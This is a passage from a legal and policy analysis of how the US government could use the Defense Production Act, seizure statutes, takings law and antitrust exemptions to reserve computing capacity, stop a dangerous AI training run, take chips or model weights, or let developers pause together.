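A rated order comes with a purchase, but a set-aside only reserves capacity. The allocation rules do not provide for paying a supplier when the expected orders never arrive. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 100,000 idle chips would cost someone $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over 60 days. Officials using rated orders have to find that money themselves, which discourages them from asking for too much. With a set-aside they have much less reason to hold back, so the release clause in item 8 matters more. Whether the Constitution would require compensation is a separate question.

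### If the model itself is the danger

Now suppose that nobody needs the cluster. Officials have read the developer's reports and believe that the finished model could help attackers disable the grid. They rewrite the order to prevent that:

| Element | Defense needs the chips | The model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Repairing grid software | Protecting the grid from the model |
| Scarce resource | Computing capacity | None |
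| Destination of the chips | Utilities with rated orders | None, or the developer's other projects |
| Condition | No unrated training on the reserved chips | No training of this model on any chips |
| End date | When the repairs should finish | No obvious date |

The government would begin with the definition of national defense, which covers protecting critical infrastructure. It could add that Congress's statement of policy in the U.S. Code calls for using the Act "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorist attacks". Guidance cited by the Institute for Law & AI also lists protecting against terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics among the uses of priorities and allocations. The government could then argue that preventing someone from creating a tool for such attacks would protect the country at least as well as repairing the damage afterward.

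The government would then argue from the wording of the Act, which lets the president allocate resources on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he deems appropriate. Dividing a resource among possible uses can include giving one use none. The government could also point out that Congress expressly ruled out wage and price controls under the Act, so it evidently knew how to withhold a power, yet it did not rule out stopping production.

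Finally, the government would argue that Title I ordinarily works by compulsion. Congress clearly meant to give the president power over private companies, and Rozenshtein makes a version of the government's argument when he calls the Act "an explicit economic-direction statute".

The developer's best answer is that allocating something means distributing it, and an order does not distribute 100,000 chips if it leaves them idle or lets the developer use them for anything except one model. The developer can also cite Congress's findings, which describe "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes" when the country cannot meet defense needs in time by other means. On that description, chips diverted from training would have to go to a defense purpose.

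The findings and Commerce's rule both treat allocation as a response to shortage, and a dangerous model does not create one. If the president could avoid this limit by calling any command a "condition", he could use the allocation of steel, electricity or chips to regulate almost any product in the economy. A carmaker, for example, might have to stop making large cars because officials thought they were unsafe.

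The objection that the Act covers production, not restriction, was weak against Biden's reporting rule but is far stronger against an order to stop a training run. It isn't decisive, because sending copper to an ammunition factory restricts someone else's use of it. A better version of the objection is that the Act allows restrictions only to support other production, and a ban imposed because training is dangerous wouldn't support any.

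Long disuse of the allocation power also helps the developer. Baker, whom Rozenshtein quotes, described the power's broad wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Commerce's August 2026 order on battery and tungsten scrap weakens the argument from disuse a little, but that order had the conventional purpose of conserving materials that American industry needs.

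The developer has the better argument from the statute's text and history against an order based only on danger. A real emergency might make judges more reluctant to block the order, particularly if the government showed them classified evidence that the model could cause mass casualties, but it would not strengthen the government's statutory argument.

The Institute for Law & AI considers an option between these two orders, in which Commerce would allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements. This scheme involves a real resource and real recipients, but its legality would depend on whether the requirements were related to distributing chips well. Commerce could plausibly favor buyers who protect their hardware from theft by foreign agents. A requirement that a model pass a biology test has less to do with distributing chips. The Institute's short answer is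 that existing powers would not be enough for a comprehensive licensing regime, which would need new legislation.

An order could have mixed motives if, for example, the utilities needed chips while officials also worried about a particular model. That worry would not automatically make the order illegal, but it would give the developer reason to question the quantities ordered. Officials could protect the order by basing those quantities on the defense program's needs and applying the same rule to every comparable cluster. If the order stopped only the model they worried about, their explanation would be hard to believe.

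### The tariff decision and the major questions doctrine

A challenger would also rely on the major questions doctrine. The latest major case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which the Supreme Court decided on February 20. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and six justices held that the law's power to "regulate" importation did not include tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the holding rested on the meaning of "regulate" and its statutory context.

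The six agreed on the result but not on the doctrine:

| Justices | View |
|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | The statute does not authorize tariffs, and the major questions doctrine confirms this |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | The statute does not authorize tariffs, and ordinary interpretation is enough to show it |
| Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | Dissented |

Roberts's discussion of the doctrine does not bind lower courts, but they must still follow earlier majority decisions that used it, including *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) on power plants and *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) on student debt. The split does little to help the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from the doctrine, because, as Roberts noted, the Court had already rejected nearly the same argument in the student debt case.

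Roberts gave several reasons for doubting that the law authorized the tariffs. The government claimed it could impose them on any product, at any rate, for any length of time. No president had used the law for tariffs in half a century. When Congress delegated tariff powers, it usually named them and set limits, such as a 15% cap or a 150-day maximum. The stakes were also enormous, since the government predicted the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

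The specimen order fares fairly well under these standards. It affects one provider for 60 days, and officials issued comparable orders in the first years of the Act. The $288 million cost of idle chips is large for a company but well below the billions at stake in the power plant case. By contrast, a national ban on frontier training that idled 20 clusters of 100,000 chips for a year would forfeit computing worth about $35 billion, before counting any effect on the economy or on competition with China. That is close to the nearly $50 billion at issue when the Court rejected a national ban on evictions in 2021.

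A ban based on danger would also lack the limits that make the power look modest. Those limits (the findings, the end date and the equitable sharing of burdens) resemble the restrictions Roberts saw in statutes that do authorize tariffs. If the government used "upon such conditions" to avoid them, it would be claiming a power much closer to the unlimited one the Court rejected.

The part of the opinion that all six justices joined could hurt the government even if a court ignored the doctrine. They read "regulate" alongside the eight other verbs in the emergency law, which include "prevent or prohibit". Section 101(a)(2) contains only "allocate". A developer could argue that Congress would have used a word like "prohibit" if it had meant to authorize prohibitions. The government's best reply is that officials had been using the power to "allocate" materials to prohibit some uses of them since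 the Second World War, so Congress knew the word covered prohibitions when it chose it in 1950.

Winning in court might not restart a run quickly. Two lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025, but as the Congressional Research Service notes, those rulings were on hold until the Supreme Court decided the case. If judges also put a ruling against a 60-day stop order on hold, the order could expire before the ruling took effect.

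### Color televisions and gold mines

The government's closest precedent under the Act is a ban on color television. On November 20, 1951, the National Production Authority, the Commerce Department agency that controlled materials during the Korean War, issued Order M-90. It banned commercial production of any set that could receive color, along with parts and attachments used only for color reception. The order also covered color equipment for movie theaters, but companies could keep making black-and-white sets. Television Digest (1951), a trade newsletter, reported exemptions for defense work, research, and closed-circuit equipment used by factories, hospitals, and schools.

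M-90 banned one product while letting manufacturers use similar materials to make its closest substitute. That helps a government lawyer defend an order against one kind of AI model. An attorney for 20th Century-Fox, which wanted to sell color theater equipment, planned to seek a change to the order by showing how little material the equipment required. If the attorney was right, the ban saved little material in that part of the market.

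In October the manufacturers had agreed with Charles Wilson, the head of defense mobilization, not to produce color sets. Television Digest reported that the agency issued M-90 to avoid antitrust problems with that agreement. It is legally safer for a company to stop because of a government order than because of a deal with its competitors. AI developers who wanted to pause together might welcome an order for the same reason.

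This also limits the precedent's value against an unwilling developer. Time magazine found the industry "more relieved than not" to be rid of color for a while, and the order led to no court ruling on how far section 101 extends. The agency relaxed the ban the next summer (Egan, 1952, *U. S. Modifies Ban on Color TV Sets*). In March 1953 it announced that it would drop the restriction in about a week (New York Times, 1953, *Color TV Set Curb to End*). Congress did not add the scarcity findings that the Act now requires until that June, so M-90 never had to satisfy them.

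The research exemption would be awkward to copy in an order on AI training. A television company could build a few experimental sets without starting mass production. Another order let laboratories obtain materials for such sets, but only for the minimum number and size needed for testing. A frontier training run is both the experiment and the main step in making the product, because the developer can copy the finished model almost for free. An order that exempted research would exempt the run, unless Commerce limited the size of exempt runs.

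Most Korean War restrictions were less direct than M-90. A September 1951 order in the Federal Register (1951) banned nickel-bearing stainless steel from a long list of products, including hubcaps, cocktail shakers and dog leashes, but manufacturers could still make them from other materials. Commercial Fisheries Review (1951) explained that an earlier order likewise barred companies from using copper in certain less essential items but still let them make the items. A similar order for AI would bar the use of scarce chips for commercial training but leave developers free to train on older ones. This is easier to defend than a ban on a model because it clearly conserves a material.

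The nickel order also let companies use up some of the metal they already had if it was wholly unsuitable for any permitted product. A developer with a training run in progress would have trouble claiming similar treatment, because its chips can do many other kinds of computing.

The other major precedent is Limitation Order L-208, which the War Production Board issued on October 8, 1942. It required nonessential gold mines to stop operating within 60 days. The Board wanted their miners and machinery for copper and other metals needed for the war. Owners kept their mines and could still do safety and repair work. The order lasted until mid-1945, and some owners later sued for compensation.

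L-208 is the better model for stopping a run that uses resources needed for defense. The order shut down gold mining, a lawful industry, to free the resources it was using, and it let owners preserve their property, much as a developer could keep a checkpoint. The Board acted under a different statute, but that statute let the president allocate "upon such conditions" as he thought appropriate. Congress reused the phrase in the Defense Production Act in 1950, five years after the gold order ended, so the government can argue that Congress accepted this kind of closure as an allocation.

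But the earlier law applied when defense needs would cause a shortage, and the country was then fighting a world war. In both precedents, gold mines and color televisions were less important than other uses of the same workers, factories or materials, and officials did not consider gold or the televisions dangerous.

### Cutting off electricity or chips

Officials could leave the training run out of the order altogether and allocate the electricity it uses. They prepared to do this on a large scale in September 1951, when hydroelectric power was running short in the Pacific Northwest. The Interior Department's Defense Electric Power Administration issued Order EO-4, printed in the Federal Register, under the Defense Production Act. Some of its limits applied only if the agency activated them:

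- a ban on uses such as advertising signs, decorative lighting and floodlit sports
- weekly quotas for particular customers or groups of customers
- no new customer with a peak demand above 100 kilowatts without the agency's approval

The order covered electricity that a company generated for itself as well as electricity it bought. Customers could apply for relief from unreasonable hardship. The order ended on March 31, 1952.

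The planned cuts would have applied first to aluminum smelters, starting with those on interruptible power. Each of the first blocks to be cut was 8 million kilowatt-hours a week. If a modern AI chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 100,000 would use about 23.5 million kilowatt-hours a week, nearly three of those blocks. The 100-kilowatt limit on new customers would be enough for about 70 chips.

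An order like EO-4 could lawfully stop a training run if a region were short of power. The shortage would be obvious, other users would need the power, and large customers are a sensible place to start cutting. But such an order is a clumsy way to stop one model. If it covered all data centers above a certain size, it would also interrupt ordinary cloud services and the use of existing models, while a developer with a second cluster in another region could move the run there. If officials cut off one data center and spared similar customers nearby, they would reveal the same ulterior motive as in a direct order.

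The Interior Department has just regained the procedures for issuing such an order. Its interim rule of December 2026 covers allocations as well as rated orders. According to Headwaters Wire, the rule adopts the Energy Department's existing regulations with revisions. Interior skipped the usual advance comment period, citing the declared national energy emergency. Energy's regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, allow the same kinds of directives as Commerce's, including orders to stop production or prohibit a use. Interior must also make written findings and get the president's approval before it controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market.

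The energy power in section 101(c) is less useful against a run already under way. It lets the president allocate materials, equipment and services to "maximize domestic energy supplies". He must first find that these items are scarce and essential, and that he cannot reasonably achieve that goal without using the power. He might use it to send a public utility the gas turbines or transformers that a developer had ordered for its next data center. That could delay future training runs by months.

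Commerce could also direct a chip company's next deliveries to defense users, which would slow a developer's expansion but leave its current cluster running. An order controlling chip sales across the whole civilian market would require the president to make the section 101(b) findings. Those findings would be easier to support for new chips than for any other part of an AI project, because a sold-out product with a waiting list of defense customers is close to what Congress had in mind.

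The power over turbines may also last longer than the power over chips. A 1975 law keeps section 101(c) in force even if the rest of the Act expires, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise. That law refers to the section as it stood in 1975, when it covered materials and equipment but not services. If Congress let the Act lapse on December 11, officials could probably still redirect a data center's generators, but they would lose the general power to allocate its chips.

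## Taking possession of models, chips or data centers

A company that receives a rated order or an allocation order keeps its property. The Act does not let the president nationalize industry today. It once let the president requisition equipment, materials and facilities, but it never provided for taking a company's shares. Many people believe the Act does allow nationalization, and Baker noticed during the COVID-19 pandemic that the mere mention of the law reinforced this belief.

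People who want the government to own AI companies would therefore need another legal route. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for seizing the companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare". Congress would have to pass a law to do that, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners just compensation, which would be much more than Ackerman proposes.

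The Trump administration has been acquiring shares in companies instead of requisitioning their property. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control. *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (Masnick, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government 5%. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) argues that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for its stakes and that the likely justifications fail. But a company can at least formally decline to sell shares, which it could not do with a requisition.

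### The requisition power of 1950

Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) let the president requisition property, or the use of it, after determining three things:

- The country needed the property for its defense.
- The need was immediate and left no time to find another source.
- The government had exhausted all other means of obtaining the property on fair and reasonable terms.

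The president then had to set a price promptly. An owner who thought it too low received 75% of it at once and had three years to sue for the rest. Suppose Title II were still in force and the president requisitioned 100,000 chips, valuing them at $30,000 each, or $3 billion. An owner who disagreed would receive $2.25 billion. If a court later valued the chips at $3.5 billion, the government would owe another $1.25 billion.

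Owners also had some right to buy their property back. When the government no longer needed a building, it had to sell it back to the original owner at fair value if the owner wanted it. Three appraisers would set that value if the two sides disagreed. Former owners of equipment generally got a chance to buy it back too, but the government did not have to offer this for fungible goods, which might include thousands of identical chips.

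Congress amended Title II in 1951, and by 1952 the president could take real property under it only through condemnation proceedings. The *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* then let all of Title II expire at the end of June 30, 1953. Congress formally repealed it in 2009, so a president cannot revive it by declaring an emergency.

The same law added the scarcity findings to the allocation power. A developer that lost an entire cluster to an allocation order could argue that Congress would not have given up requisition and narrowed allocation on the same day if it wanted allocation to be used for requisition. The government could answer that the two powers had always been separate, and that Congress did not change the broad wording about "conditions".

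### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. Truman did not use Title II, although it was available. Sawyer made the companies' presidents the operating managers, and the mills kept running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

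In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government admitted to the U.S. Supreme Court that it had not met the Act's conditions. It called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman relied instead on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

The Court ruled against Truman 6–3 on June 2, less than eight weeks after the seizure. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Congress could authorize the taking of private property, but Truman had made that policy himself. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had only preserved the status quo until Congress could act, and had promised to accept whatever it decided.

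Later courts have relied most on the concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where whether he can act may depend on events. His power is weakest when he acts against the express or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had written laws on when and how the government could take property, and Truman had followed none of them.

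A seizure of an AI project could fall into any of the three:

| Seizure | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The president takes a data center after its owner refuses an order under a law that provides for seizure | Authorized | Congress prescribed this remedy |
| The president takes a cluster for military work without placing such an order | Against the will of Congress | He skipped the procedure Congress wrote |
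| The president takes a cluster to stop a dangerous model | Disputed | No seizure law addresses this danger, but Congress ended the general requisition power |

For the last of these, the government would rely on Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result in *Youngstown* but not with all of Black's reasoning. Clark thought a president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for a particular type of crisis, but that without one, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. The surviving seizure laws are about supplying the armed forces, so officials could argue that Congress has laid down no procedure for a model that might cause mass casualties. Justice Harold Burton also distinguished the steel dispute from "an imminent invasion or threatened attack".

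The developer would answer that Black's opinion does not allow a seizure based only on urgency. It could also point out that Congress did address the danger of nuclear technology. The U.S. Code section *Acquisition of production facilities* expressly authorizes the government to requisition facilities that make special nuclear materials, with just compensation. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI. A court might tolerate a very short seizure in response to something close to an attack, but a president who held a cluster for months while Congress was in session would probably lose, as Truman did.

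### Stockpiled chips and the hoarding ban

Section 102 of the Act, which is still in force, prohibits hoarding of materials the president has designated. The president must first publish a notice designating a material as scarce, or as one whose supply hoarding would threaten. The U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* (2018) then bars anyone from accumulating it beyond the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption, or to resell it above prevailing market prices.

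President Trump delegated this power to the Department of Health and Human Services on March 23, 2020, according to Manley, Yoon and Lee (2020), in *As Enforcement Against Hoarding and Price Gouging Escalates Amidst the COVID-19 Crisis*. Within days the department designated respirators, ventilators and other medical supplies. On March 30 the FBI found about 192,000 N95 masks, 598,000 medical gloves and 130,000 other items. The health department used the Act to order the supplies "immediately furnished to the United States", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice and Department of Health and Human Services Partner*. The government sent them to medical workers in New York and New Jersey. Becker's ASC's *Federal government seizes 900k hoarded medical supplies* reports that the owner was to receive the supplies' pre-pandemic fair market value.

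This was the closest officials have recently come to requisitioning goods under the Act. But section 102 forbids hoarding without mentioning confiscation, so the order to hand over the masks presumably rested on the priority or allocation power. Courts have hardly ever considered the hoarding ban, so its scope is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Feds Seize PPE Using Unlitigated Hoarding Statute* (2020) warned that lawyers could tell businesses little about what they were allowed to keep.

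The president could probably designate AI chips under section 102, since they are materials and can be scarce. He might also try to designate computing capacity. Section 102 refers only to materials, but O'Melveny's *Department of Health and Human Services Triggers Price Gouging and Hoarding Provisions* (2020) lists sterilization services among the 2020 designations.

Proving that a developer had hoarded chips would be harder. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips, will install another 50,000 in three months, and is storing 200,000 that it cannot power for two years. The first two groups meet ordinary business needs. The third might not, especially if the developer bought those chips to keep them from a competitor. The developer could reply that chips are hard to get and that any sensible company orders early. It could also argue that "accumulate" means acquiring more,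 so keeping chips it bought before the designation does not break the law.

Section 102 is much easier to use against a speculator who buys chips to resell at inflated prices than against the owner of a working data center. The owner is using the chips, and renting out computing time is not reselling them. The section fits model weights even less well, because a developer that keeps its weights secret has not reduced anyone else's supply of a scarce material. Section 102 might therefore help officials put idle chips to use, but it gives them no way to take over a training run or obtain a model.

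### The plant-seizure power outside the Act

The president still has a power to seize plants under section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, a law mostly about the military draft. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* contains the current text, which works in four steps:

1. The president orders articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to procure exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. The order must tell the company that it falls under section 18.
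2. If the order would cost more than $25 million, the president must first notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session.
3. The company refuses the order, or fails to give it precedence, deliver on time, produce the right quality or accept the price that the law provides for.
4. The president may immediately take possession of the company's plant, mine or other facility, operate it to produce what the government needs, and pay rent.

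Clark thought Truman should have used the 1948 law. He noted that in September 1918 the government served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania metal stamping company and seized its plant the same day. He also noted that the 1948 law covers a company that "fails" to deliver as well as one that refuses. A developer that accepted an order and tried to fill it on time could therefore still lose its facility if it missed the date.

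Congress made this much slower in 1973 by adding the waiting period. An order above $25 million must wait 60 days, not counting any recess of more than three days. At $2 per chip-hour, $25 million pays for 100,000 chips for a little over five days. A final adjournment breaks the count, so the 60 days for a notice sent in early December 2026 would probably have to start again in the new Congress. The law also lets either house block the order by resolution. This veto is probably invalid, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar one in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but the notice and waiting requirements could survive without it.

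An ordinary rated order does not expose a company to seizure. An executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code applies the Defense Production Act's priority rules to section 18 orders "where appropriate", so the Pentagon could place a section 18 order using the same paperwork as for a rated order. But if the paperwork does not mention section 18, the government has not taken the first step toward seizure.

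Section 18 is also hard to apply to AI developers because it covers "articles or materials" and does not mention services. A cloud provider could argue that computing time is neither an article nor a material. An order for a copy of a model on a storage drive would at least involve a delivery, but the developer would still dispute whether the model is an article.

The president can take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order, so ownership matters. If the developer that refuses an order rents its cluster, the data center belongs to a cloud provider that has not refused any order. Officials might claim the developer's rights as a tenant, but those may be little more than a contract for computing time.

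If officials took a developer's own data center, they would find model weights on its servers. The law lets them operate the facility, but it is unclear whether that includes using the owner's trade secrets. They would also need people who know how to run the system. When Truman seized the steel mills, production continued because managers and workers stayed at their jobs, but section 18 does not require a company's engineers to work for the government.

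The government cannot use this power just to stop a dangerous model. It may operate a seized facility only to produce what it needs, and leaving the chips idle produces nothing. A seizure could interrupt a training run, but only as a side effect of military work taking over the cluster.

Section 18 might have given the Pentagon a somewhat better argument against Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic was already supplying Claude, which helps show it could produce the item. Section 18 also doesn't expressly let a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, although Anthropic could have argued that the exception in Commerce's rules applied here too. An order above $25 million would still have needed the 60-day notice, far longer than the three days Hegseth gave the company. Seizing a data center would have done little to produce a retrained model without Anthropic's staff.

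The wartime law on industrial mobilization has no dollar limit or waiting period, but it allows the government to seize only plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" and whose owners refuse an order. To seize a data center, the government would have to show that it is a manufacturing plant. If Congress has not declared war, the government might also have to show that the conflict counts as one.

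### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if the seizure is lawful. Courts usually measure this by what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller, or by rent if the possession is temporary.

Chips are fairly easy to value because companies buy and rent them every day, though the government and the owner might disagree about whether compensation should include a price increase caused by a shortage. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court let the government exclude the value that its own wartime demand had added to a tugboat it took. On that reasoning, a chip owner could claim a price raised by demand from commercial AI companies, but not an increase caused by the government's rush to buy.

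A developer's largest loss from a seizure might be the delay to its next model, but compensation usually covers only the property taken, not the owner's other business losses. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), after the Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha for several years. It held that the company could claim for the customers it lost as well as for rent. A developer that lost its only cluster could make a similar claim, but it would have to prove how many customers left because of the seizure.

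If the developer was renting, it might receive nothing. Two cases from the First World War point in opposite directions:

- In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year. A customer with a valuable contract to buy some of that steel got no compensation, because the government had taken the steel and not the contract.
- In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had requisitioned the power from a plant at Niagara Falls, cutting off a paper mill that held a lease on some of the water. The mill won, because it had a property right in the water.

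A developer that buys computing time by contract looks more like the steel customer, while one that leases a whole data center has a better chance of being treated like the paper mill.

### Forbidding use instead of taking possession

The government may owe nothing if it leaves the property with its owner and only forbids its use. The main precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), which arose from the wartime order that closed the gold mines. The Court of Claims had ruled that several owners deserved compensation. The Supreme Court reversed because officials had not occupied, used or taken title to the mines. It treated the order as one of many wartime restrictions that cost people money without taking their property.

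Justice John Marshall Harlan objected in dissent that compensation should not depend on whether officials had planted an American flag at the mine. Who holds a mine makes little difference to an owner who cannot work it. The government had planted a flag at a coal mine it took over during a labor dispute in 1943, and the Court had made the government pay for some of the mine's losses.

The case gives officials a financial reason to prohibit training on a cluster rather than take possession of it. If they took possession of 100,000 chips for 60 days, the government would owe about $288 million in rent. If they only barred the developer from training on those chips, the government might owe nothing. The developer could still use the chips to serve customers with existing models, so it would lose less than the gold miners did.

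*Central Eureka* does not guarantee this result. The case arose from a world war, and since 1978 the Court has usually judged restrictions by their economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Under that test, a 60-day halt would probably not require payment. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer would have a much stronger claim if the government permanently banned the use of a finished model that had no value apart from that use.

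An order that reserves a cluster for government contractors falls between the two. The owner keeps possession, but the government decides who uses the machines. If contractors occupied most of the cluster, the owner could argue that the government had taken the use of its property and owed rent for any time the contractors had not paid for. If the cluster sat unused, officials would cite *Central Eureka*, but the owner could reply that the government had kept the capacity for itself, which it did not do with the gold mines in that case.

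### Putting a price on weights

A developer could probably claim compensation for secret weights, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But weights are much harder to value than chips, because developers rarely sell the weights of their best models and there are few sales to compare. The government and the developer would probably propose very different valuation methods.

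The government would favor basing compensation on cost. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses 216 million chip-hours, or $432 million of computing at $2 each. The developer would say that this leaves out salaries, data, failed experiments and everything it had learned from earlier models, and would prefer to count future earnings. If it expected the model to earn $400 million a month for ten months before a better one replaced it, it might claim $4 billion, more than nine times the government's figure. That forecast is uncertain, because a competitor might release a better model in the third month. If the model is only half-trained, even the developer may not know what the finished product could do.

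The price also depends on what officials take. If they copy the weights and keep them secure, the developer still has its model and can sell access to everyone else. The government could argue that it owes only a license fee. The developer would reply that it has lost the government as a customer and that each extra copy increases the risk of theft. If the weights leaked, they would lose most of their value as a secret, and the Court recognized in *Monsanto* that disclosure can destroy property in a trade secret. If officials took every copy and barred the developer from using the model, the government would owe the model's full value.

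Officials might argue for lower compensation on the grounds that a model too dangerous to release has no lawful market. That argument would be harder to make if they had taken the model for military use. The developer could not simply charge for the model's military importance, because compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

The difficulty of setting a price could help a developer stop a seizure before it happens. In *Youngstown*, the Court rejected the government's argument that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could sue for money later. It did so partly because earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for an unlawful seizure, and partly because the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. A developer could make both points about its weights and add that a court cannot make a leaked model secret again.

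## Using the Act to let developers slow down together

If the leading developers agreed among themselves to train more slowly, the government would not have to allocate or seize anything. But they are competitors, so such an agreement could break antitrust law. Section 708 gives companies a defense to antitrust claims if the government sponsors and supervises their agreement. It does not expire, so officials could still use it even if most of the Act lapsed on December 11.

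### Why a joint pause is an antitrust risk

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits to competition of an agreement between competitors against the harms. They treat a few kinds of agreement, normally including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means illegal regardless of the reasons for them. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause might also be illegal per se, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

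The risk depends on how the pause works. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. The scheme has several versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
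| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one developer's failed test still holds back another's model |
| The developers sign an agreement with one another | High, because they commit to limit supply |

Developers would trust a pause more if it came with written commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

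A court might not accept safety as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that their products might cause a catastrophe for people who never bought them, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause. But even a developer that expected to win would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

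Four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies agreed on September 12 to slow down, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly supported him. The subscribers argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

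The evidence described so far looks weak. Supporting a proposal in public differs from promising a rival to limit training, and the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask the government for regulation. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the companies had exchanged firm commitments.

### The procedure in section 708

The current text in the U.S. Code requires roughly these steps:

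1. The president finds that current conditions may pose a "direct threat" to national defense or to preparedness programs.
2. The president handles the agreement himself or delegates it to a Senate-confirmed official, the sponsor. Obama's 2012 order already delegates this authority to the heads of departments with other powers under the Act, including Commerce and Homeland Security.
3. The sponsor consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before consulting any company. The sponsor also needs the Attorney General's permission to begin.
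4. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, with the Attorney General's approval. New rules require public notice and comment, and the sponsor must publish them at least 30 days before they take effect. FEMA already has general rules that sponsors in other departments have used.
5. The sponsor chairs the meetings where companies draft the agreement. The Attorney General and the FTC chair, or their delegates, take part. The sponsor gives seven days' public notice of each meeting and has a full transcript made. The public may attend unless the subject is one that the law allows officials to discuss in private, such as classified information or trade secrets.
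6. The sponsor approves the agreement, certifies in writing that it is necessary, and sends a copy to Congress.
7. The Attorney General consults the FTC chair and then finds in writing that a less anticompetitive agreement, or no agreement at all, could not reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can take effect once this finding is in the Federal Register.
8. The companies carry out the agreement, sometimes through plans of action, which set out particular methods and need the same approvals. They keep records for officials to inspect, and a federal employee attends every meeting.
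9. The agreement expires after five years unless the sponsor and the Attorney General renew it. Either of them can change or end it sooner.

The sponsor can skip the ten-day consultation if the president personally determines that an agreement is needed because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The president must then publish the rules and meeting notices as soon as practicable. This exception would help developers respond to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but it would not help them slow down to prevent one.

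A company that follows the agreement has a defense to civil and criminal claims under federal and state antitrust law. It must prove that its actions were within the scope of the agreement and that the government "actively supervised" it. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws. Once officials end an agreement, the defense does not cover anything the companies do afterward.

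The defense also applies only to agreements "initiated by the President", so developers can't make a private deal and ask the government to approve it later. Section 708 would not protect the companies for what they said to one another in September 2026, because the president had not started the process.

Section 708 also provides a narrower defense against claims for breach of contract. A developer that missed a customer's deadline could use it if the main cause was something the developer did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. The developer would still have to limit the customer's losses as far as possible.

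### Medical supplies and munitions

Trump delegated the power to make voluntary agreements to the Health and Homeland Security secretaries on March 27, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The resulting agreement on medical supplies, which FEMA ran, took effect on August 17. It brought manufacturers and distributors together with officials to plan the supply of scarce goods such as protective equipment. Competitors that divide customers among themselves usually break antitrust law, so these companies would have wanted the Act's antitrust protection before discussing who should supply which hospitals. The agreement was due to expire in August 2025 under the five-year limit.

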